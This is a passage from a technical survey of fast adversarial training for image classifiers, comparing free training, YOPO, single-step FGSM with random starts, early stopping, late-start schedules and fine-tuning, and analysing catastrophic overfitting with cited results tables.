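At a radius of 2/255, the best setting was m = 4, which gave 64.4% clean accuracy and 43.4% under PGD-50. An ordinary network scored 76.0% and 0.05%. More replay, at m = 8, lowered clean accuracy to 58.1% and PGD-50 accuracy to 40.0%, possibly because the network made fewer passes through the data. The m = 4 run was equivalent to 92 ordinary epochs and made 23 passes, close to the 25 or so of the best CIFAR-10 run. At m = 8, the equivalent of 92 epochs would allow only 11 or 12.

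At 4/255 Shafahi and colleagues compared free training with PGD-2 and also tried larger networks:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-50 | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, free, m = 4 | 60.2% | 31.9% | 1 |
| ResNet-101, free, m = 4 | 63.3% | 34.4% | about 1.7 |
| ResNet-152, free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | about 2.4 |
| ResNet-50, PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.4% | 3.46 |

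With the same network, two separate attack steps gave 4.5 points more robust accuracy and nearly four points more clean accuracy than free training. The time ratio of 3.46 is higher than the 2.33 or 3 that the two counting rules give for two steps, so some of it is probably due to the software.

A free-trained ResNet-152 came within half a point of the robustness of the ResNet-50 trained with PGD-2, but took 2.4 times as long to train as the free-trained ResNet-50. Free training therefore saved about 30% of the training time at roughly equal robustness, compared with 71% when both methods trained a ResNet-50. The larger network also needs more computation to classify each image. The comparison doesn't include a ResNet-152 trained with PGD-2, which might have been more robust than either network.

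### YOPO: attacking through the first layer

In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), a different group from the one that devised TRADES, kept separate attack steps but made most of them require very little computation. Their method, YOPO, exploits the fact that only the network's first layer receives the perturbed image directly.

Write f₀ for the first layer, θ₀ for its weights, and p for the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attack needs is

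∇_δ L = p · ∇_δ f₀(x + δ, θ₀)

The first factor, p, requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network. The second requires only the first layer. PGD recomputes both at every step. YOPO computes p once, holds it fixed for several steps, and recomputes only the cheap factor. The version called YOPO-m-n processes a minibatch as follows:

1. Run the perturbed pictures forward and backward through the whole network to get p.
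2. Move the perturbation n times, using the fixed p and a fresh gradient of the first layer each time.
3. Repeat items 1 and 2 until there have been m rounds.
4. Add up the weight gradients at the m perturbations that ended the rounds, and update the weights once with the sum.

YOPO-5-3 thus moves the perturbation 15 times with about five full passes. Most of those passes also supply weight gradients, as in free training. Zhang and colleagues describe Free-m as essentially YOPO-m-1, except that free training updates the weights after every pass and YOPO updates them only after finishing with the minibatch. They chose the later update because of momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each weight update into the next. They warn that overfitting becomes a serious problem if momentum builds up over several versions of the same pictures.

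The benefit of the extra steps depends on the first layer. If it is a plain convolution, as in many residual networks, its output is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Since p is also fixed, all n steps point in the same direction and amount to one step n times as long. YOPO-5-3 with steps of 2/255 would then be a five-step attack with steps of 6/255, close to the full-length steps of free training.

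### The optimal-control derivation

Zhang and colleagues arrived at YOPO through control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. They treat the network as such a system, in which each layer is a moment in time, its input is the state at that moment, and its weights are the controls. The image is the starting state, and the loss depends on the final state. The controls are chosen to lower the loss, and adversarial training adds an opponent who can shift the starting state by up to ε to raise it. This kind of two-player contest is called a differential game.

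Pontryagin's maximum principle is a classic theorem giving conditions that any optimal solution to a control problem must satisfy. It splits one large problem into a small problem for each moment, which here means for each layer t. Leaving out any penalty on the weights, each layer has a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

H_t = p_{t+1} · f_t(x_t, θ_t)

Here f_t is the layer, x_t is its input, and p_{t+1} is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, which ordinary backpropagation already computes. At the optimum, each layer's weights maximise that layer's Hamiltonian with x_t and p_{t+1} held fixed. The worst-case perturbation minimises the first layer's Hamiltonian, p₁ · f₀(x + δ, θ₀), and does not appear directly in any other layer's Hamiltonian. YOPO applies this condition by fixing p, improving the perturbation using only the first layer, and then updating p.

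A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019) asked why p needs updating at all if the perturbation is tied only to the first layer. It needs updating because the later layers still affect the perturbation, though only through p. The theorem describes the optimum, where p already has the right value. During an attack, each change to the image changes the activations in all later layers, and p changes with them. The theorem does not bound the error from using an old p, so only experiments can show how many steps can safely reuse it. Another reviewer noted that the theorem assumes layers with smooth second derivatives, whereas the residual networks in the experiments use ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

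### How much faster YOPO was

Zhang and colleagues tested YOPO on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. On MNIST, YOPO-5-10 matched PGD-40 training in about a fifth of the time, with 96.3% accuracy under a 40-step attack compared with 96.6%. Simply shortening the training attack to ten steps cut accuracy to 77.0%. Their results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-20 | Minutes |
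|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 233 |
| PGD-3 | 90.1% | 39.2% | 1,134 |
| PGD-5 | 89.7% | 43.9% | 1,574 |
| PGD-10 | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD-10 and slightly more robust, though it still took twice as long as ordinary training. Much of the speed-up came from training for fewer epochs, 40 for YOPO against 105 for PGD. Each epoch took about 26 minutes with PGD-10 and about 12 with YOPO-5-3, which made YOPO-5-3 2.2 times as fast per epoch. The difference in epochs accounts for the remaining factor of 2.6. Zhang and colleagues suggested that YOPO may need fewer epochs because it uses the intermediate perturbations for training, but a NeurIPS reviewer found no support for this in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues also did not train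 PGD-10 for 40 epochs to see how much worse it would do.

The TRADES experiment in "You Only Propagate Once" is a fairer test because every run lasted 105 epochs and the weight update used only the final perturbation. On a smaller residual network, ordinary TRADES with ten attack steps took 633 minutes and reached 44.5% accuracy under PGD-20. The YOPO version, with three full passes for the attack and four quick steps after each, took 259 minutes and reached 46.1%, with higher clean accuracy. Reusing p therefore made training 2.4 times as fast without reducing measured accuracy, although each figure comes from a single run.

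The comparison between YOPO and free training is less informative. Zhang and colleagues ran free training with its developers' code, and it took nearly three times as long as their ordinary training, although the two need almost the same arithmetic. The gap between 476 and 667 minutes may therefore reflect the software as much as the methods. Shafahi and colleagues responded by training the same type of network with m = 10 and YOPO's larger batch size, and reached 48.03% against YOPO's 47.98%. Under AutoAttack, a YOPO network that Croce and Hein retrained from the published code reached 44.8%, compared with 41.5% for the free-trained one. But that free-trained network was not the one trained with the larger batch size, and Shafahi and colleagues had found that batch size affects robustness.

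Sharing a pass between the attack and the weight update can also make training fail. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) shared passes this way when training on a mix of clean and adversarial images. Its networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations by their mean and variance, taken either from the current batch or from running averages over earlier batches. When the attack used the running averages and training used the current batch, reusing the gradient made the loss NaN (not a number). The paper conjectured that the mismatch between the two gradient paths was the cause.

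### What "free" training saves

Free training takes about as many passes per weight update as standard training, but it saves no passes per visit to a picture compared with PGD-7. With m = 8, each visit takes eight forward and backward passes, the same as PGD-7 on the higher count. The saving in the CIFAR-10 experiments came entirely from visiting each picture about 25 times instead of about 200. Free training makes each visit more productive by updating the weights eight times. But Shafahi and colleagues compared it only with full-length PGD runs, so their results do not show how well PGD-7 would have done with 25 visits.

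In the short CIFAR-10 runs of Wong and colleagues, free training and PGD-7 took equally long to reach 45% robust accuracy. At m = 8, the 80 epochs of free training amount to ten visits to each image, as do the 10 epochs of PGD-7. Free training therefore had no speed advantage at that target once PGD-7 was run without unnecessary visits.

A short schedule also hurt free training on ImageNet. At a radius of 4/255, Wong and colleagues cut the schedule from the equivalent of 92 epochs to 30, with m = 3, and robust accuracy fell from 31.1% to at most 27.8%. They had not tuned the schedule for free training and cautioned that more epochs might recover the lost accuracy. With m = 3, 30 epochs allow only ten visits to each picture, which was apparently too few on ImageNet.

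## Single-step training with a random start, 2020

Wong and colleagues thought free training worked because each new minibatch started from the perturbation left over from the previous one instead of from the clean images. They reasoned that starting from random noise should work just as well in plain FGSM training, and that replaying minibatches might be unnecessary.

### One step from random noise

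Their version of single-step training handles each minibatch as follows:

1. Change every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the noisy pictures forward and backward through the network, and move every pixel value by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip any total change larger than ε back to ε.
4. Update the weights on the resulting pictures with a second forward and backward pass.

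A longer step leaves less of the random noise in the final perturbation. With a step of ε, a pixel value reaches the edge of its allowed range only if the noise had already moved it in the same direction as the step, which happens about half the time. A step of 1.25ε takes 62.5% of the values to the edge, and a step of 2ε takes all of them there, regardless of the noise.

Wong and colleagues varied the starting perturbation and the step size on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They trained an 18-layer residual network for 30 epochs, averaged results over three runs, and tested with 50-step PGD restarted ten times. The last row shows the same network trained with PGD-7 for 40 epochs.

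| Start of the attack | Step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| Leftover perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% | 12.2 |
| Random noise | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| Random noise | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| Random noise | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| PGD-7 | 2/255 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

Adding random noise at the start made single-step training work where it had failed completely, without extra computation. However, the best step size was close to sizes that still failed. Robust accuracy rose with the step size up to 10/255, but steps longer than 11/255 led to catastrophic overfitting and 0% robust accuracy.

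Wong and colleagues caught the collapse with little extra computation by running a five-step PGD attack on one training minibatch at the end of each epoch and stopping if accuracy had suddenly dropped. Stopping early preserved robust accuracy of 38.9% with the clean start and 40.4% with the 16/255 step. Clean accuracy was only about 71% in both cases, probably because training stopped before the learning rate, the size of each weight update, had decreased.

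Tramèr and colleagues' random start, which had failed on MNIST, used half the radius for noise of a fixed size and half for the gradient step. Wong and colleagues repeated this method with ten random seeds and got a mean robust accuracy of 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. A single network, like the one behind the 2017 result, could have scored almost anywhere in that range. Replacing the fixed half-radius noise with uniform noise over the whole radius raised the mean to 72.9%. Also using a full-length step raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

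Their explanation was that a network needs to train on changes of every size, whereas the older recipe changes each pixel value only by −ε, 0 or ε. Their own run with leftover perturbations fits this poorly. If its first perturbation was zero, as in free training, nearly all its changes were also −ε, 0 or ε, yet the network reached 42.4%.

The paper's claim that single-step training is as effective as PGD training holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. But with the newer training techniques, PGD-7 was 4.6 points better than the best single-step run and took 5.7 times as long.

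The random start later scored lower under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that, for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, FGSM with a random start reached 35.8% at 8/255, while plain FGSM reached 0%. Plain FGSM did better at smaller radii, scoring 61.6% against 54.9% at 4/255 and 74.7% against 71.5% at 2/255. The noise probably weakens the training attack by leaving many pixels changed by less than the radius allows, which is a drawback wherever plain FGSM does not collapse.

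### Proof on MNIST and a test on ImageNet

Because a weak attack can make a fragile network look robust, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks by exact verification. This method turns the network into linear constraints with some whole-number variables, and a solver checks whether any perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. They trained two networks at a radius of 0.3, one with a single step and one with 40-step PGD, and verified both at 0.1. The single-step network was provably correct on 96.8% of test pictures and the PGD network on 96.7%. Under a PGD attack at the same radius, their accuracies were 97.5% and 97.7%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for at most about 1% of test pictures on either network.

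The verification result rules out gradient masking as the explanation for the measured robustness, at least for small networks at a third of their training radius. At the full radius of 0.3, the verification problem was too large to solve in a reasonable time. Under the PGD attack at that radius, the single-step network had 88.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the PGD-trained network.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on four consumer graphics cards and compared it with free training on the same machine:

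| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Single step | 60.9% | 43.4% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.4% | 43.3% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Single step | 55.5% | 30.2% | 12.1 |
| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.4% | 31.1% | 52.2 |

Robust accuracy is nearly the same, but the single-step networks lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy at the smaller radius and five at the larger. The comparison of hours overstates the speed advantage of single-step training, because only the single-step run used mixed precision, which does much of the arithmetic with shorter numbers. Mixed precision alone cuts free training from 52.2 to 38.8 hours.

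The rest of the gap comes from the number of epochs. The single-step run made 15 passes through the data, which take about as much computation as 30 ordinary epochs, and the free run took the equivalent of 92. This ratio of 3.1 is close to the 3.2 measured when both use mixed precision. The single-step method seems to tolerate short schedules better, since its 30.2% at 4/255 beats the 27.8% that free training reached with the same amount of computation.

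### What made up the speed-up

The paper's best-known result is a CIFAR-10 network that reached 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, where PGD training had taken more than 80 hours. Most of this difference came from changes unrelated to the attack. Wong and colleagues borrowed mixed precision and a cyclic learning rate from DAWNBench, a competition for training ordinary networks quickly. The cyclic learning rate rises steadily to a peak and falls back to zero, which lets a network converge in tens of epochs instead of hundreds. Wong and colleagues also used a much smaller network than Mądry and colleagues had.

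They then applied the same techniques to all three methods and looked for the shortest run that reached 45%:

| Method | Original recipe, minutes | With the new techniques, minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 4,966 | 17.5 | 284 |
| Free, m = 8 | 674 | 17.4 | 39 |
| Single step | | 6.3 | |

From the original PGD-7 recipe to the single-step run, training became about 780 times as fast. That number breaks down into three factors:

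| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10 epochs instead of 205 | 20.5 |
| Smaller network and mixed precision | 13.9 |
| One attack step instead of seven | 2.8 |

The timings do not separate the effect of the smaller network from that of mixed precision. On ImageNet, mixed precision made training only 1.2 to 1.35 times as fast, so the smaller network probably accounts for most of the second factor. The third factor is a net figure, because single-step epochs took about a quarter as long as PGD-7 epochs but the method needed 15 of them instead of 10.

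### Ordinary training became faster too

Faster arithmetic and shorter schedules do not lower the cost multiplier if they speed up ordinary training just as much. In the timings of Wong and colleagues, the new techniques made both PGD-7 and free training, again the stand-in for ordinary training, about 14 or 15 times as fast. An epoch of PGD-7 took 7.4 times as long as an epoch of free training with the original recipes and 8.0 times as long with the new techniques. Only cutting the attack steps from seven to one lowered the ratio, to 1.9.

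Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, directly compared adversarial training with ordinary training. They trained a 50-layer residual network for 150 epochs with each method, on two graphics cards. Their attacks limited the overall length of the perturbation (its Euclidean norm) instead of the change to each pixel value, but both kinds of attack need the same number of passes.

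| Training | CIFAR-10, hours | Multiplier | Restricted ImageNet, hours | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.2 | 1 | 17.7 | 1 |
| One step | 2.9 | 2.3 | 39.8 | 2.2 |
| Seven steps | 9.1 | 7.4 | 127.5 | 7.1 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones. On both datasets, the single step lowered the multiplier by a factor of about 3.2. The one-step networks were less robust to large perturbations than the seven-step networks, but more robust to small ones.

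Goodwin and colleagues also reported that single-step training on eight cards was about as fast as standard training, but the standard run used two cards. On eight cards, standard CIFAR-10 training took 0.7 hours, single-step training took 1.1 hours (about 1.6 times as long), and seven-step training took 3.0 hours (about 4.3 times as long). These ratios are lower than on two cards, possibly because the cards must exchange weight gradients once per update, which takes the same time however many attack steps there are.

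### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Short schedules had a further benefit for adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and followed robust accuracy on the test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule cut the learning rate to a tenth, and then declined to 48.6% by epoch 200. Loss on the adversarial training pictures kept falling all the while. They called this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

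| Dataset | Radius | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from continuing to train a published robust network, and its final accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

The test loss of ordinary networks usually keeps improving during training, so standard practice is to train for as long as possible. With PGD training, however, the second half of a 200-epoch run makes the network less robust. Stopping soon after the first drop in the learning rate halves the computation and raises robust accuracy by about eight points.

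Robust accuracy can also peak sooner if the first learning-rate drop comes earlier. Rice and colleagues tested this with an 18-layer network, whose best robust accuracy was 53.3% with the drop at epoch 100 and 52.6% with it at epoch 60. A run could therefore end shortly after epoch 60, in less than a third of the original length, and lose less than a point. Unlike mixed precision, this change shortens only adversarial training, so it reduces the multiplier per run when the ordinary network gets the full schedule.

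Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training, because using the test images would be cheating. The chosen network scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the network from the best point in training. Attacking the held-out images after every epoch adds only about 2% to the computation of an epoch with ten attack steps.

This finding undermined several comparisons. By stopping plain PGD training early, Rice and colleagues got a robust accuracy of 57.7%, above the 56.6% that had made TRADES seem a clear advance over PGD training. Both results used the same type of network and the same attack. When they let TRADES run to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. The 45.8% from Mądry and colleagues, the usual baseline for free training, YOPO and single-step training, probably also came from an overfitted network, which would mean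 that these faster methods had matched a PGD result lowered by overfitting.

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) supported this view in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, noting that in recent benchmarks most proposed improvements helped less than stopping training early. They compared the code for dozens of methods and found that basic settings, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the training schedule, were inconsistent. Robust accuracy was more sensitive to these settings than researchers had thought.

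Single-step training suffers from both catastrophic and robust overfitting. Catastrophic overfitting is exposed by a stronger attack on the training images, whereas robust overfitting appears only on new images, under the same attack used in training. Rice and colleagues found that training with the recommended step of 10/255 collapsed on the 200-epoch schedule, and they had to reduce the step to 7/255. Robust accuracy then peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. A 50-epoch cyclic schedule avoided the decline and finished at 46.8%. The short schedule in the six-minute recipe therefore also helped keep single-step training working.

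### Attacking only late in training

Another way to save computation is to skip the attack for part of training. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, tested whether adversarial examples are useful early in training. They trained a wide residual network with PGD-10, then attacked the finished network with examples built from its own weights at earlier epochs. Examples from the early epochs had little effect, while those from after the first drop in the learning rate were far more effective.

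*On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) reached a similar conclusion by measuring how close attacks came to maximising the loss. Well-optimised attacks improved robustness when used later in training, but very hard examples at the start may even have kept the model from learning useful features.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained on clean pictures until the training loss levelled off and switched to PGD-10 for the rest. If an adversarial epoch takes M times as long as an ordinary one, and a share s of the epochs is ordinary, the whole run costs s + (1 − s)M times as much as ordinary training. Their adversarial epochs took 6.7 times as long as ordinary ones, and the timings imply a switch after about 55% of the 155 epochs:

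| Training | Hours | Multiplier | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 1 | | |
| PGD-10 throughout | 14.7 | 6.7 | 86.8% | 48.5% |
| PGD-10 from the switch | 7.8 | 3.5 | 87.9% | 49.7% |
| PGD-10 throughout, stopped early | 10.9 | 5.0 | 87.1% | 49.2% |
| PGD-10 from the switch, stopped early | 4.1 | 1.9 | 87.9% | 53.6% |

The last run used less than twice the compute of ordinary training, even with a ten-step attack. It also remained more accurate under a 100-step attack, at 51.2% compared with 46.5% for training with PGD-10 throughout.

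The accuracy gain is less certain than the time saving, and it varied between networks. Without early stopping, a late start added 3.4 points for an 18-layer residual network but only 1.2 for the wide one and 0.1 for a 50-layer one. With early stopping, the wide network gained 4.4 points, the 18-layer one gained 0.5 and the 50-layer one lost 0.7. The stopping rule also used the loss on clean test images, which leaks information from the test set. The best figure, 53.6%, is about three points below what Rice and colleagues got by stopping full PGD training of the same architecture at its peak. The two groups used different weight decay, one of the settings that Pang and colleagues had warned about, so the late start may not have caused the shortfall. The time saving also shrinks on a shorter schedule, from 47% to 28% when Gupta and colleagues roughly halved the number of epochs.

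Later experiments confirmed that the first epochs need no attack, but their results differed on how many epochs can be trained this way. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, switching to adversarial training after the learning rate had dropped hurt both clean and robust accuracy. An experiment in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024) switched at epoch 180 and still matched the robust error of full adversarial training within the few remaining epochs. However, the comparison used the end of the full run, when robust overfitting may already have raised its robust error.

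Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, used AutoAttack and found a smaller saving. With 20 ordinary epochs out of 100, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.21%, against 36.23% for PGD training throughout. Clean accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.0%, and training took about 17% less time. They also varied the ordinary share:

| Ordinary share of epochs | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
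|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 40.1% | 40.4% | 40.2% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 35.1% |

Switching at 55%, as in the 2020 experiments, would have lowered accuracy by about four points here. The learning rate may explain why the results conflict. Wang and colleagues lowered it gradually from the first epoch, so weight updates in the attack phase were small after a late switch, whereas Gupta and colleagues switched while the learning rate was still at its full value. The 2025 networks were also weak by the standards of PGD training. Croce and Hein had measured 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues.

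### Fine-tuning an ordinary network

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) added ten epochs of adversarial training after ordinary training. (This is Alexander Wong, not Eric Wong, who worked on the single-step method.) The learning rate then started low, to preserve what the network had learned from clean images. It rose for a few epochs and then fell quickly, which left little time for robust overfitting. In their tests, holding the learning rate steady for longer improved robustness on the training images but reduced it on the test images.

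On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned wide residual network reached 88.2% clean accuracy and 51.7% under PGD-20, after 486 minutes. Jeddi and colleagues report a reduction in training time of up to ten times compared with PGD training. The 486 minutes seem to exclude the ordinary training that came first, since they list about 750 minutes for ordinary training of the same network. Both stages together take about 1,240 minutes, which is 1.65 times as long as ordinary training and a quarter of the roughly 5,000 minutes listed for full PGD training. Someone who already has a trained network would need only the second stage, which takes about two thirds as long as the first.

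In their ImageNet experiments, ordinary pretraining on more images improved robustness, even though no adversarial examples were made from the extra images. At a radius of 2/255, fine-tuning a standard ResNet-50 took 32 hours and gave 69.5% accuracy on clean images and 43.0% under PGD attack, compared with 68.0% and 45.0% for PGD training, which took about 280 hours. The same fine-tuning gave 74.5% and 50.5% when the ResNet-50 had first been trained on a billion-image collection.

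Like earlier comparisons, the CIFAR-10 comparison uses a weak baseline. Jeddi and colleagues compared their 51.7% robust accuracy with the 2017 network's 45.8%, but early-stopped PGD training of the architecture they used had already reached 57.7% under a 20-step attack. Compared with that result, fine-tuning had about six points lower robust accuracy and about two points higher clean accuracy. Jeddi and colleagues tested only with PGD, and Gupta and colleagues did not use AutoAttack either, so both sets of results are probably somewhat high.

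*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (August 2025) is a much larger comparison, covering 40 pre-trained networks, six datasets and 1,440 training configurations, tested with AutoAttack and with common distortions such as blur and noise. With 50 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, networks from ordinary supervised pre-training performed best, which supports the idea of starting from an ordinary network. With only five epochs, or when training changed just the final layer, networks from adversarial pre-training were clearly better. The datasets were small, so these results may not carry over to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The fine-tuning used ten attack steps per update, which by the paper's estimate required ten times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

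## Why single-step training collapses and what the repairs cost, 2020 to 2026

Single-step training saves the most computation, but a run can lose nearly all its robustness partway through, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues handled it by checking for it and stopping early. Later work looked for the cause and for a repair that would not cancel out the time saved.

### A collapse, batch by batch

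Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the event in the finest detail so far. Pan trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a radius of 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three random seeds. Between the last healthy save and the next one, the network changed as follows:

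| Measurement | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when the two attacks push the image in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. After the collapse, the single step no longer points near a damaging perturbation. The network classifies the resulting images correctly, so the training log looks normal even though the network is, in effect, training on clean data.

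Weak tests also fail to detect the collapse. Under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, measured accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10, a ten-step attack, was breaking the network. Checking for collapse therefore requires an attack with more than three steps.

In checkpoints saved every 25 batches, the main drop in accuracy under PGD-10 took about 75 batches. The cosine in the table started to fall 200 to 300 batches earlier, going from 0.79 to 0.32 while accuracy still held. Measurements taken once per epoch are too infrequent to catch this warning reliably.

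Individual images also became vulnerable at different times. Pan followed 1,000 held-out images and found that 16% of those robust at the start became permanently vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did. Most of the images that failed early were ones the network had classified by a small margin. In a second, independently trained network, images became vulnerable in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

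### How a single step can miss

A single FGSM step reliably finds the worst perturbation only where the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation radius. If the gradient changes direction within that radius, the step can produce a harmless perturbation.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned this condition into a measurement called gradient alignment:

A = E [ cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

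Here η is random noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε for each pixel value, and E is the average over images and noise. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear within the radius and close to 0 if gradients at neighbouring points are nearly at right angles.

In their CIFAR-10 run, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so the single-step attack had been nearly as strong as the multi-step one.

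The usual random starting weights help explain why FGSM training works at first. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment starts at 0.5 or higher in a very wide network with one convolutional layer. They measured 0.85 in an untrained 18-layer network, but training can then lower alignment.

The researchers found the mechanism in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, trained at a radius of 10/255. During the collapse, one filter grew much larger than the rest and became a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that also amplifies pixel noise. A little noise in the image could then switch many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, the researchers could not find particular filters responsible.

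### Is the step too long or too regular?

Hoki Kim, Woojin Lee and Jaewook Lee also studied the distorted loss surface in 2020. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) summarises their finding as a sharp peak in the loss along the direction of the FGSM step. A full-length step passes over the peak and ends where the loss is lower.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured this pattern by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. The network classified 38% of images correctly with a step of 3/255, 91% with 5/255 and 58% with 9/255. Its accuracy under PGD was below 0.2% at all three radii. Robust networks lost accuracy steadily as the FGSM step grew.

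Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. They argue that a fixed, fairly large step lets the network lower its loss only in the narrow region where the step lands, and that varying the step prevents this. Wong and colleagues had similarly attributed the random start's success to more varied perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier found evidence against variety as the main factor. They changed PGD-10 training so that every pixel value moved by exactly ε up or down, which removed all variation in size. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD-10. They also trained with FGSM without noise, using a fixed step of 7/255 for a radius of 8/255. With early stopping, this gave 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% from a random start and well above the 36.4% from a full 8/255 step.

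They concluded that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. For noise over the full radius, a step of length α and clipping at ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel value is

√( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With the recommended α of 1.25ε, this is 0.89ε, or about 7/255. When the perturbation is shorter, the loss only has to be nearly linear over a shorter distance.

Perturbation length cannot be the whole explanation either, because De Jorge and colleagues prevented collapse with perturbations longer than those of plain FGSM. Their method adds noise of up to 2ε and then takes a full step of ε, without clipping. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change is about 1.5ε.

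An ablation by Teymourian and colleagues also suggests that variety matters less than their theory implies. Their method draws a random step length for every pixel value, up to a limit that depends on how curved the loss is. On a dataset where collapse is common, removing the random draw lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based limit lowered it to 17.2%.

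Non-linearity of the loss fits all these results better than length or variety alone. A shorter step needs the loss to be nearly linear only over a shorter distance, a curvature-based limit shortens the step when the loss is far from linear, and strong noise seems to smooth the loss. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss surface after noisy training and found it about as undistorted as after training with an explicit penalty on non-linearity.

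### A hidden trigger or a drift in the weights?

Non-linearity describes a collapsed network's state but doesn't explain what the network has learned or why further training fails to restore its robustness. Two papers from 2026 address these questions.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares collapse to a backdoor attack. In such an attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures, and the network learns to choose a particular class whenever the pattern appears. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations come to contain a weak trigger for each class, and that the network then recognises the perturbation through one internal pathway and the picture through another. This would explain why a collapsed network does well on both clean and FGSM pictures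 and badly on everything else.

To test the idea, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushed individual perturbations away from their class average. At a radius of 16/255, single-step training with a random start ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10 without this term and 34.0% with it. The result supports a role for patterns shared within a class, although the extra term may also have stabilised training in some other way.

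Other evidence in the same paper fits the trigger explanation less well. If perturbations contain triggers that identify the class, those for different classes should be separate. They were clearly separate in a healthy network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that the second pathway dominates the gradient, and say that triggers make up only a small part of the perturbations in one of the methods they studied.

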